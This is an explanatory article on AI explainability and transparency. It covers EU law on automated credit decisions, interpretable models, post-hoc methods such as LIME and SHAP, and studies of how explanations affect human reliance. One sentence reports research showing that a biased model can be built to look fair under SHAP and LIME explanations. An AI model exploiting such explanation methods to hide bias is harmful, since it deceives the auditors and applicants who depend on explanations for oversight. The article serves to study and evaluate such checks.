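# Explainability and transparency of AI systems for users and auditors

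## What must be explained or disclosed, and to whom?

Explainability and transparency are two requirements that researchers, companies and lawmakers place on artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Explainability is the degree to which people can understand how a model reaches its decisions. A model is the part of the system that turns inputs, such as the figures on a loan application, into an output, such as a credit score. Transparency is the disclosure of information about an AI system across its lifecycle, from data and design to operation. Both became harder to achieve once developers let programs learn decision rules from data instead of writing rules by hand that a bank employee could look up. A neural network, a model built from many layers of simple numerical steps, may hold millions of learned numbers, and nobody can tell from reading them why it turned down a particular customer.

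*Trustworthy AI* (Li, Qi and colleagues, 2021), a survey written for people who build AI products, separates explainability from transparency. Researchers had been using both terms, along with "interpretability", inconsistently. In the survey, explainability concerns how a model decides, while transparency concerns what an organisation discloses about the whole system, as it might for any other software. A bank can meet one requirement and fail the other. It could publish everything about its data and testing while running a network that no one understands, or it could use a two-line formula and refuse to say where the formula came from.

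### From the data to the audit

Li and colleagues divide the life of an AI product into five stages and sort the available techniques by stage and purpose. The following summarizes their chart for these two requirements.

| Stage | For explainability | For transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Data preparation | Collecting explanations | Recording data provenance |
| Algorithm design | Interpretable models; post-hoc explanations | None listed |
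| Development | Benchmarks for explanations | None listed |
| Deployment | User interface; human intervention | User interface; human intervention |
| Management | Auditing; joint research; joint work on regulation | Documentation; auditing; incident sharing; joint research; joint work on regulation |

Collecting explanations means asking the people who label training data to record their reasons along with their answers. For a reading-comprehension system, labelers might mark the sentence that supports each answer, so that developers can train the model to do the same. Data provenance is a record of where the data came from, what they depend on and how they were processed.

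At the design stage, developers can choose an interpretable model, which is simple enough for a person to follow its calculation directly. If they use a black box instead, a model whose calculation is too complex to follow or is a company secret, they can add a post-hoc explanation, an account of the model's behaviour that a separate method produces after training. Benchmarks can then test the explanation. In one that the survey describes, crowd workers mark the words that led them to judge a text hateful or offensive, and researchers check how well the model's ranking of words matches. A good match shows that the explanation looks sensible to people, but does not show that it describes the model accurately.

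The transparency column is empty for design and development, so outsiders learn what a team did at those stages mainly from documents. Li and colleagues want these to cover the system's purpose, data sources, hardware, configuration, working conditions, expected use and performance. A model card describes a model's purpose and characteristics, and a datasheet describes a dataset. A system log records what the system did while running, which lets engineers trace a failure afterwards, as makers of self-driving cars do. Model cards and datasheets describe a system in general, so a customer with a complaint needs the log to find out what happened in their case.

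An audit is a structured check, by the developer or an outsider, of whether a system meets stated requirements. Auditors interview staff, read documents and code, work through checklists and run tests. Li and colleagues note that internal auditors can examine a system's entire lifecycle without exposing trade secrets, while independent auditors do more to win public trust. Through incident sharing, developers report failures to a common collection, such as the AI Incident Database, so that other companies can avoid them.

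### An applicant, a bank and an auditor

Suppose a bank uses a model to decide on loans. A refused applicant wants to know why the model turned her down and what she could do to qualify. She also needs to see the data the bank used, because even a good model can reject her over a mistyped income. The bank's executives want to find defects in the system before they cost money, so they need its error rates, the kinds of customer for whom it performs badly and the conditions under which its makers tested it. An auditor checking whether the bank follows the rules learns little from one explained decision. The auditor needs the datasheet, the logs of many decisions and preferably a chance to run invented applications through the model, such as pairs that differ only in the applicant's sex.

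Li and colleagues see several dangers in disclosing everything to everyone, although it would be simpler. The training data contain other customers' finances, and competitors could copy the scoring method. Detailed knowledge of the mechanism also helps attackers. In the bank's case, a fraudster who knew the exact thresholds could shape an application to clear them. Li and colleagues also worry about over-reliance, which means accepting an AI system's advice when it is wrong. For example, an ill-chosen explanation may lead a loan officer to follow a bad recommendation. They conclude that system owners should decide separately how much to disclose to public users, operators and auditors.

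Privacy, secrecy and security are much weaker reasons to withhold information from an auditor bound by confidentiality than from the public. Secrecy is also a convenient excuse for a company that does not want to be checked, and a European court has heard a case in which a firm invoked it.

### What EU law asks

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, someone subject to a fully automated decision with serious effects can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), when CK asked for this information, the firm told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal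 weighting. The information she received, including a score, showed very good credit standing, although the profiling had marked her as unable to afford €10 a month. Austria's data protection authority ordered the firm to disclose more. The firm claimed trade secrecy, but a federal court ruled against it in 2019. The City of Vienna then refused to enforce that ruling because it considered that the firm had done enough, although the firm had disclosed nothing further.

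A Vienna court asked an expert what information CK would need. The expert recommended nearly full disclosure: the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data are given the same value. The expert said the firm should also disclose a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

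In February 2025, the European judges set a different test, holding that CK had "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. According to the Court's summary of the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the judges suggested telling the person how far different data would have changed the result. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the protected material to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests on each side. National law may not automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

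Li and colleagues recommend roughly this split, with an intelligible account for the person and the protected detail for an authority. CK's experience suggests why an authority needs that detail. An explanation can be short, clear and false, and the person who receives it usually has no way to check.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, adds duties for systems that it classes as high-risk, including those for assessing loan applications, as Euronews (2025) reported. The European Commission's *Article 13*, the official text as of July 2026, requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to design it so that the deployer, here the bank, can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, tested accuracy, foreseeable risks and human oversight measures. Where relevant, the instructions must describe how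 the bank can collect, store and interpret logs. Details of the training data and of performance for particular groups of people are required only "when appropriate", and information on the system's capacity to explain its output only "where applicable".

The European Commission's *Article 86* gives the applicant herself the right to obtain from the bank "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on her that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right also covers decisions that an employee makes on the basis of the model's output, whereas the GDPR rule at issue in CK's case concerns decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. Neither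 article obliges a bank to use an interpretable model.

As of December 2026, Article 13 does not yet apply. The European Union postponed it in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The article will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the EU product laws in Annex I.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* gives the Act a general starting date of 2 August 2026, and none of the exceptions mentions Article 86, so the right to an explanation already applies on its face. But it concerns only high-risk systems, and the rules that define "high-risk" start in December 2027. In a working document on the proposal, the Council of the European Union reasoned that no system counts as high-risk until those rules apply, while duties elsewhere in the Act, such as Article 86, may already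 apply. On that reading, the right covers no systems until then, and a refused applicant has to rely on the GDPR. An applicant refused by a private bank could wait longer, because under the European Union's amended rules, a high-risk system that enters service before 2 December 2027 stays outside the Act unless its design changes significantly after that date.

### Models that a person can read

A bank will find the Court's test easiest to meet if people can read its model. Take an invented scorecard that gives 35 points for high income and 25 for low debt, with approval at 30:

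score = 35 × (high income) + 25 × (low debt)

Suppose a bank gives applicants 35 points for high income and 25 for low debt. An applicant who meets both conditions scores 60, and the bank approves her. Without low debt she would score 35, and the bank would still approve her. Without high income she would score 25, and the bank would refuse her. She can therefore see that her income made the difference. An auditor can see that the bank approves everyone with a high income and nobody else, so low debt earns points but never changes a decision.

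The scorecard is a linear model that multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Other kinds of model are also readable if they are small. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, each depending on the previous answer, that leads to a decision. A rule list is a sequence of if-then statements, and the first one that fits decides the case. An additive model also adds up a contribution from each input, but it uses a curve instead of a fixed weight. For example, points for income might climb steeply at first and then level off. A reader can inspect one graph per input.

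In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued that people should use interpretable models wherever a decision can seriously harm someone. She points out that an interpretable model comes with its own explanation, which is faithful to what the model computes. A post-hoc explanation of a black box must differ from the model somewhere, because an explanation that matched it everywhere could replace it.

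Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to predict whether someone will be arrested again. COMPAS needs more than 130 factors. If staff mistype 1% of entries, and errors are independent, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99<sup>130</sup>). The score also leaves out how serious the current charge is. Judges have to consider that separately, and Rudin suspects that many do not know this, though they could see the omission if the model were open.

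Rudin denies that black boxes generally predict much better than simpler models, an advantage that would weaken these complaints. On well-prepared structured data, meaning tables of meaningful quantities such as age or income, she finds little difference between complex and simple methods. She worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from trouble tickets, inspection reports and cable records going back to the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. Accuracy improved more when the team could interpret a model's results, notice errors in the data and reprocess the data. The most accurate final models used few, meaningful inputs. She also reports that a list of three rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, predicts re-arrest as well as COMPAS does.

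This is good evidence that a black box is often unnecessary, but it does not prove that one never helps. The grid project is Rudin's own, and COMPAS is only one commercial product, although she also cites comparisons in which standard and interpretable methods predicted re-arrest about equally well. Li and colleagues take the more common view that interpretable models lose some accuracy, and they credit deep networks and boosted trees (large collections of small decision trees) with better results in recent industrial systems. Part of the disagreement is about what to compare. Rudin objects to comparing models on a fixed dataset, and to comparing a decision-tree method from 1984 with a neural network from 2018. Her case is strong for loan decisions because loan files are structured data, and a bank can easily check it by training both kinds of model and comparing their accuracy. Vendors have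 less reason to try, because a company that charges for each prediction would struggle to sell three rules that anyone can copy. Rudin thinks only policy can overcome that obstacle.

Size limits the approach even on structured data. Li and colleagues note that very complex trees and rule sets become incomprehensible, and Rudin cites the finding that people can handle only seven items at once, give or take two. A full decision tree that is twenty questions deep has more than a million endpoints. The refused applicant could still follow her own path of twenty questions, but no auditor could read the whole tree to learn how the bank treats other applicants.

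Interpretable models are harder still to build for images and text. The brightness of a single pixel means nothing by itself, so a list of weights on pixels would be unreadable. Li and colleagues also report that conventional interpretable models perform poorly on image and text tasks. Rudin grants that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision and that interpretability is much harder to define there, but she maintains that developers can build in some forms of it without losing accuracy. One compromise is to place a simple, readable component inside a larger network, such as one that compares a new case with stored typical examples. Some researchers regard attention, which weights parts of a network's input, as such a component. Others disagree because very different attention weights can lead to similar predictions. These hybrids leave much of the network opaque, and most work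 on explaining these systems has gone into post-hoc methods.

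## How are black-box decisions explained, and do the explanations match the model?

Post-hoc methods explain a finished model. Most produce feature attributions, which are scores for how much each input contributed to an output. Suppose the bank replaces its scorecard with a black box that uses the same two facts about an applicant and the same pass mark of 30. Nobody outside the company that built it can read the calculation, but the bank can enter any application and see the score.

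| High income | Low debt | Black-box score | Old scorecard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 | 0 |
| Yes | No | 20 | 35 |
| No | Yes | 10 | 25 |
| Yes | Yes | 60 | 60 |

Suppose a model gives a loan applicant a score of 60 for her high income and low debt, and she gets the loan. High income alone would earn 20 points and low debt alone 10, so the combination adds another 30. Any explanation that gives each fact a single number has to assign those 30 points to one fact or split them between the two.

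### LIME: fitting a simple model nearby

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. LIME makes many altered copies of the case, each with some features switched off, and runs the black box on every copy. For a text, switching off a feature means deleting a word, and for an image it means greying out a patch. LIME then fits a simple linear model, g, to the black box's outputs:

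g = φ<sub>0</sub> + φ<sub>1</sub> × (high income) + φ<sub>2</sub> × (low debt)

It chooses the three numbers φ<sub>0</sub>, φ<sub>1</sub> and φ<sub>2</sub> that make this sum over all the copies as small as possible:

Σ closeness × (black-box score − g)<sup>2</sup>

LIME gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original case. It calculates closeness as exp(−D<sup>2</sup>/σ<sup>2</sup>), where D is the copy's distance from the original case and σ is a width that the user sets. When there are many features, LIME also limits how many can appear, to keep the explanation short.

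The loan model has only four possible applications, so LIME can use them all. If it weights them equally, the best fit gives income 35 points and low debt 25, with φ<sub>0</sub> at −7.5. This stand-in predicts scores of −7.5, 27.5, 17.5 and 52.5, each 7.5 points away from the black box's score. Its fidelity, meaning how closely it reproduces the black box's outputs, is therefore imperfect.

Now suppose the user sets a narrow width, so that the application with neither advantage has almost no weight in the fit. The best fit to the other three gives income 50 and low debt 40, with φ<sub>0</sub> at −30. It reproduces those three scores exactly, but it predicts −30 for the application with neither advantage, whose actual score is 0. Low debt has gone from 25 points to 40 for the same model and applicant, only because the neighbourhood changed.

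Ribeiro and colleagues warned that there may be no faithful linear explanation if a model is highly non-linear even near the case being explained. They suggested estimating the fit and showing it to the user. That would reveal the error of 7.5, but a perfect score on three applications would not show whether the explanation fits the fourth.

LIME can nevertheless find real defects. In one example, a classifier sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on messages it had not seen. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words unrelated to religion, such as "Posting" and "Host", which could not be seen from the accuracy figure. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

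### SHAP: sharing out the score

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed a more principled way to divide the points. Their method, SHAP, uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a payout among players who earned it together. SHAP adds the features one at a time, records how much each changes the output, and averages over every possible order:

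φ<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>S</sub> [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here M is the number of features, S runs over every group of features that excludes feature i, and |S| is the size of the group. The value v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are known. The factorials give the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i.

In the loan example, the baseline is an application with neither high income nor low debt, which scores 0. High income adds 20 points if it is added first, but 50 if it is added after low debt, raising the score from 10 to 60. Low debt adds 10 points if it is added first and 40 if it is added after high income.

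- Income: (20 + 50) / 2 = 35
- Low debt: (10 + 40) / 2 = 25

The two attributions add up to 60, the full difference from the baseline. Lundberg and Lee call this local accuracy. They proved that Shapley values are the only additive attributions that satisfy local accuracy and two other conditions. A missing feature must get zero, and a feature's attribution must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every combination of other features.

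This result is weaker than it sounds because it leaves the choice of v(S) open. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of these methods, points out that this choice has consequences of its own. SHAP usually compares an applicant with the average customer, and the facts not yet known are commonly filled in in one of two ways. Suppose half the bank's customers have both advantages and half have neither, so the average score is 30 and our applicant is 30 points above it. Drawing the missing fact from all customers gives income 17.5 points and low debt 12.5. Drawing it only from customers who share the known fact gives each 15, because high income and low debt always occur together in this example. Both results are valid Shapley values for the same model, customers and applicant.

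Cost is another problem. Twenty features form more than a million groups, so software usually estimates the values from a sample.

### Saliency maps and gradients

For images, the usual explanation is a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that mattered most to the model's output. The simplest kind uses the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one pixel changes slightly. Software can compute the gradients for all the pixels at once.

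Gradients vanish wherever the output levels off. Suppose a model's output rises with income x until x reaches 1 and then stays flat, so that f(x) = min(1, x). At x = 2 the gradient is 0, which suggests that income is irrelevant, although an applicant with no income would score 0 instead of 1. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, used this function to argue for a method called integrated gradients. It averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline x′ to the actual input and multiplies the average by the distance:

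(x − x′) × ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> f′(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Along the path from a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so it averages ½. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives income an attribution of 1, which equals the whole change in the output.

The choice of baseline affects the attributions here too. For images, the baseline is often completely black, so a black pixel in the input gets zero attribution however the network uses it, because x − x′ is zero.

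Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree even when they use the same baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a model that outputs the smaller of two inputs, here 1 and 3, with a baseline of 0 for both. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the input of 1, because it alone determines the output. Shapley values split the credit equally, because raising either input alone from 0 leaves the output at 0. The researchers concede that preferring one answer seems "somewhat subjective".

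### Plausible explanations and faithful ones

A saliency map that highlights the bird in a photograph is plausible, meaning that it seems reasonable to a person. It is faithful only if it reflects what led the network to its answer.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple test of whether a saliency map reflects what a network has learned. The researchers replaced a trained network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, and drew the map again. A map that explains what the network learned should change completely. Plain gradients passed this test, as did GradCAM, which uses gradients at a late layer of the network. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative signals, produced almost the same map no matter how many layers the researchers randomized. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that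 traces outlines in an image without using the network.

Randomising the model's layers scrambled the signs of the integrated gradients attributions almost at once, but the outline of the bird stayed visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. A viewer could easily have mistaken the picture for a real explanation.

The test was an important warning, but it does not permanently rank methods. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reported that the results depend on the task. When images contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object and gave a visibly different map for a random network. When an image contains only one object, a good explanation probably looks much like a drawing of the outlines.

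Developers can also train a model to produce plausible explanations by penalising attributions that fall outside the region a person has marked as relevant. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) tested whether this changes which features the model relies on. They pasted pictures of clothing onto photographic backgrounds and added misleading clues, such as a coloured square in the corner that usually matched the type of garment. Training on the explanations raised their agreement with the garment's outline by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy improved by at most 1.6 points on average when the clues stopped being reliable. Showing the model the garment without its background worked better, with average gains of up to 4.8 points.

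### What the numbers leave open

An explanation can be faithful to the model's calculation and still not tell an applicant what would happen if her circumstances changed. SHAP attributed 35 of our applicant's 60 points from the black box to income and 25 to low debt, the same as the weights in the old scorecard. She might subtract 25 from 60 and conclude that she could take on more debt and still pass with 35. That would be true under the scorecard, but the black box would give her 20 points and refuse her.

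Reading the attributions more carefully would not have helped her. Even combined with the scores of 0 for neither factor and 60 for both, they show only that income alone scores 10 points more than low debt alone. Income alone could score 35, 20 or any other number.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this for continuous inputs. The theorem covers every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, for a model that just adds up a separate contribution from each input, an input's attribution depends only on its own contribution.

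A complete attribution method can give an input the same attribution in two models that respond to it in opposite ways. Suppose one model's score rises steadily from 0 at x = 0, passing through 1 at x = 2. A second model's score also starts at 0, but climbs to 2 at x = 1 and then falls, passing through 1 at x = 2. With a baseline of x = 0, a complete method must give x = 2 an attribution of 1 in both models, because both scores are 1 higher than at the baseline. Yet a small increase in x from 2 raises the first model's score and lowers the second's.

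The theorem concerns someone who uses attributions to decide between two possibilities, such as whether a higher income would raise or lower the score. Sensitivity and specificity are the probabilities of recognising each possibility correctly, in the worst case over all the models that fit it. If the range of possible models is rich enough, as it is for ordinary neural networks, then

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

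Tossing a coin achieves ½ + ½ = 1, so the attributions alone cannot guarantee a better answer than guessing about an effect's direction or whether the model responds to a feature at all. The theorem does not imply that every such inference is wrong, and it does not apply to linear models, for which these methods recover the weights correctly.

A worst case might be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on eight standard datasets, including one on credit approval. They trained ten networks on each dataset and checked the attributions against how the networks responded to changed inputs. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, perhaps because those networks had learned fairly simple rules. No method did well on images.

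As a remedy, they propose changing the input and running the model again. Our applicant's bank needs only one extra run to find that she would score 20 without low debt. The European judges suggested a similar kind of explanation in CK's case. Broader questions can take many more runs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that checking ten features together for a small effect could take about 20,000 runs, even assuming a limit on how abruptly the output can change.

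Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, asked when an explanation gives the reader information about a model. The bank might be using any of the models consistent with the applicant's score and what is publicly known. An explanation rules some of them out. Günther and colleagues call it informative if the remaining models form a less complex set than the original, with complexity measured by how well a set of models can fit random noise.

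By this standard, SHAP values are uninformative if the model could be any decision tree, but informative if the tree is known to be shallow. Gradients correctly describe sufficiently small changes, but they are uninformative if the model could be any smooth function, because the reader cannot know how small is small enough. The reader can work that out if there is a known limit on how steep and how curved the function is. Likewise, if the bank in the loan example also disclosed that its model adds fixed points for each fact, the reader could work out every possible score from 35 and 25.

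This makes the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues seem more like a reason to require further disclosure than a reason to reject attributions. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers state how simple or stable the model is, or guarantee that an explanation holds for all inputs close to the applicant's. They doubt that current local methods alone would satisfy Article 86 of the AI Act. Their result partly supports Rudin's case for interpretable models, though a network's output can change gradually enough for gradients to be informative even when the network is far too large for a person to read.

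Applicants could not check such a statement themselves, but an auditor with access to the model could. Auditors also have to consider deliberate deception. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) reports that a biased model can be built to look fair in SHAP and LIME explanations.

### When retraining changes the reasons

When a bank retrains its model, the explanation for a decision may change even if the model's accuracy does not. Suppose salary and bonus rise and fall together and predict repayment about equally well. The model from one training run may rely more on salary, and the model from the next run, which differs only in its random choices, may rely more on bonus.

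Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A faithful ranking agrees with the attributions from each model, a stable one stays the same after retraining, and a complete one ranks every feature without ties. In Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, "complete" instead means that the attributions add up. The proof is that a complete ranking must put either salary or bonus first, and a stable one must keep that order for every model, but some model has the opposite order, so the ranking isn't faithful to that model.

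To see how common the problem is, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 models on each of 77 public datasets, changing only the random seed. They counted a dataset as unstable if more than 10% of the models ranked at least one pair of correlated features in its less common order. This happened in 52 datasets, or 68%. One pair is enough to make a dataset count as unstable, so this does not mean that 68% of rankings are useless. Datasets with more features also have more pairs that can flip. The rate was 93% for datasets with at least 20 features and 35% for those with fewer.

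In a simulation with 10,000 loan applications and five related kinds of income, the main reason given to 43.2% of the refused applicants depended on which of 25 models the researchers used. In real loan data from Lending Club, an American lender, all the rankings were stable. Some inputs were correlated there too, but one in each pair was clearly more important. The main concern for lenders is therefore inputs that are both closely related and similarly important.

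Caraker and colleagues recommend training several models, averaging each feature's SHAP values, and reporting a tie where the average does not separate two features. On a German credit dataset, a person's job and whether they had a telephone swapped order in 40% of comparisons, and averaging over 25 models reduced this to zero. But 25 models are not always enough. For two nearly identical measurements in a breast cancer dataset, the order still differed between averages of 25 models about 30% of the time.

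The average also describes many models, but the bank used only one of them to refuse the applicant. EU law requires an account of the procedure actually applied, which the average does not provide. To explain a particular deployed model, Caraker and colleagues suggest giving its own SHAP values alongside the average, with a warning that the model's own values are unstable. The applicant would then learn that her bonus was the main reason this time, and that her salary might have been the main reason under an equally good model.

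## Do explanations help people make better decisions?

An explanation can describe a model accurately without helping a loan officer make better lending decisions. To test whether explanations help, researchers ask people to make a series of decisions with advice from an AI system, and show explanations to only some participants. They measure four outcomes. Satisfaction is how much participants like the explanation, and understanding is how well they can tell what the model does. Trust is their attitude towards the system, which researchers usually record with a questionnaire. Decision quality is how often their final answers are right.

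An explanation may improve one of satisfaction, understanding, trust and reliance without improving the others. A loan officer may like a clear chart but misread it. She may understand that the model relies heavily on income and still not know whether it is wrong about a particular applicant. If the chart makes her trust the system more, she will do better when its advice is right and worse when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies, notes that people also rely on systems they distrust when they have no alternative. The bank wants appropriate reliance from her, which means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

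### One hundred cases

Suppose loan officers decide 100 yes-or-no cases with the help of an AI that is right in 80 of them.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, out of 80 | 60 | 72 |
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 20 | 10 | 16 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 10 | 4 |
| Correct decisions | 70 | 76 |

There are only two possible answers, so an officer who rejects a wrong one gets the case right. The totals are therefore 60 + 10 = 70 and 72 + 4 = 76.

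The bank could truthfully report that explanations raised accuracy by six points. But the officers now catch 4 of the AI's errors instead of 10, and they would have scored 80 by accepting everything. They are also no better at telling good advice from bad. Without explanations, they rejected 30 answers, of which 20 were right and 10 wrong. If they had accepted 60% of those 30 at random, they would on average have accepted 12 more right answers and 6 more wrong ones, which is exactly the change in the table, so a note telling them to accept more advice could have had the same effect.

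*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reported a similar pattern in earlier research. Explanations had improved people's performance only where the AI alone beat both the people alone and the best human-AI team. In that situation, almost anything that makes people more likely to follow the AI's advice will raise their score.

### What the pooled experiments found

The most recent meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), found that adding explanations to AI advice improved people's performance very slightly. It pooled the results of 33 studies in which people chose between fixed answers. Among 7,706 participants, those who received AI advice with an explanation scored 0.09 standard deviations higher than those who received only the advice. If the standard deviation, a measure of how much scores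 vary between people, were 11 percentage points, the gain would be about one point. Compared with no help at all, advice with an explanation improved performance by 0.52 standard deviations, so most of the benefit probably comes from the advice.

The average gain of 0.09 may be an overestimate. The gain was 0.28 in the studies that Haag judged most prone to bias, but only 0.05 in those least prone to it, which could easily be chance. The small average also doesn't seem to hide large gains in many of the studies, because when Haag removed five unusual results, the average stayed at about 0.1 and most of the variation between studies disappeared.

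The gain was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar past cases and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but the differences between these types were not statistically significant. A counterfactual describes a small change to the input that would alter the output, such as a higher income. One type can still do better in individual experiments. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which similar cases were the only kind of explanation that improved non-experts' performance.

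An earlier and broader meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but did 0.23 worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The officers in the example also do worse than the AI alone when they score 76 with an AI that scores 80. Explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI did together.

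Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered much more than explanations did. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment by Cabrera and others that used the same design for several tasks. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy and the AI with 73%, and together they reached 69%. On bird photographs, people scored 81% and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. If so, an explanation cannot easily make up for a person's lack of skill.

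### Comparing a dashboard with chatbots

Perhaps people need to ask questions instead of looking at a fixed chart. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 306 online participants, who each judged ten loan applications. They first decided alone, using eleven facts about each applicant. After seeing advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time, they could change their answer.

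A control group saw only the advice. A second group had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including SHAP scores, counterfactuals and a tool for trying out different inputs. A third group got the same explanations from a scripted chatbot. The fourth group's chatbot also brought up the three facts that each participant had relied on most. The fifth group could type any question to a chatbot running on GPT-4, a large language model.

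| Group | Final accuracy | Agreed with the AI | Switched from a wrong answer to right advice | Kept a right answer against wrong advice | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 62% | 74% | 35% | 57% | 22 |
| Dashboard | 65% | 86% | 50% | 29% | 34 |
| Scripted chatbot | 67% | 89% | 60% | 23% | 52 |
| Chatbot using the person's reasons | 64% | 85% | 52% | 26% | 45 |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 63% | 89% | 48% | 11% | 62 |

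The differences in accuracy between groups were not statistically significant, and every group was less accurate than the AI. The clearest effect appeared when the AI's advice was wrong. People who saw only the advice kept a correct answer 57% of the time, compared with 11% for those with the GPT-4 chatbot, who spent almost three times as long on the study. This gap is too large to dismiss, although individual scores are imprecise because each person saw only about three wrong recommendations.

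People with the dashboard or a scripted chatbot found the AI more understandable and predictable than the control group did, but they did not rate it significantly higher on reliability or general trust. He and colleagues write in their summary that conversation improved understanding compared with the dashboard, but their tests found no significant difference. When participants named the most important facts about an applicant, those with the GPT-4 chatbot matched the SHAP ranking worst. People who reported more understanding and trust also tended to over-rely on the AI more. He and colleagues suspect an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people believe they understand something much better than they do.

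### Making advice easier to check

There is a good case for explanations that save people work. Vasconcelos and colleagues found in 2023 that explanations can reduce over-reliance when they make checking the AI's answer easier than doing the task alone. Suppose an AI reports that an applicant's bank statements list the same payment twice. Searching forty pages for it might take an officer an hour, but an explanation that gives the two page numbers lets the officer check in a minute. A SHAP score of 35 for income doesn't make checking easier, because nothing in the applicant's file shows whether 35 is correct.

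People seem to want material they can check. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online, to assess an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims. Two source documents were a click away in the same window. Participants overwhelmingly named these documents as the most useful information, whether or not the AI was right and whether or not they had an explanation. Those who also had a written explanation used the documents less, although they went back to them when the explanation seemed flawed. Every group had the documents, so the experiment could not measure how much the documents reduced over-reliance. Convenience probably matters, because in an earlier study that Warren and colleagues cite, people opened linked sources only 22–28% of the time.

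More detail about an AI's reasoning does not necessarily help people judge whether its advice is right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people assess used-car prices with an AI that combined photographs and technical specifications. Some participants also saw what the AI concluded from each source separately. The researchers chose cars so that the combined advice was right 75% of the time, whether or not the two sources agreed. Participants followed the advice more when they saw the sources agree, as if agreement showed that it was right, but did not change their behaviour when they saw the sources conflict. Written explanations also increased acceptance without making people better at spotting errors. They did raise accuracy, as one would expect when people accept more advice from an AI that is usually right.

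Designers can also make people think before they accept advice. One technique, cognitive forcing, requires people to commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. Raees and Papangelis list it among the measures that improved reliance, but list explanations based on features or similar cases as having no effect. Later results are less encouraging. In the loan experiment by He and colleagues, everyone answered first, but many still gave up correct answers. The chatbot that returned to people's own reasons did not produce better reliance than the plain scripted one.

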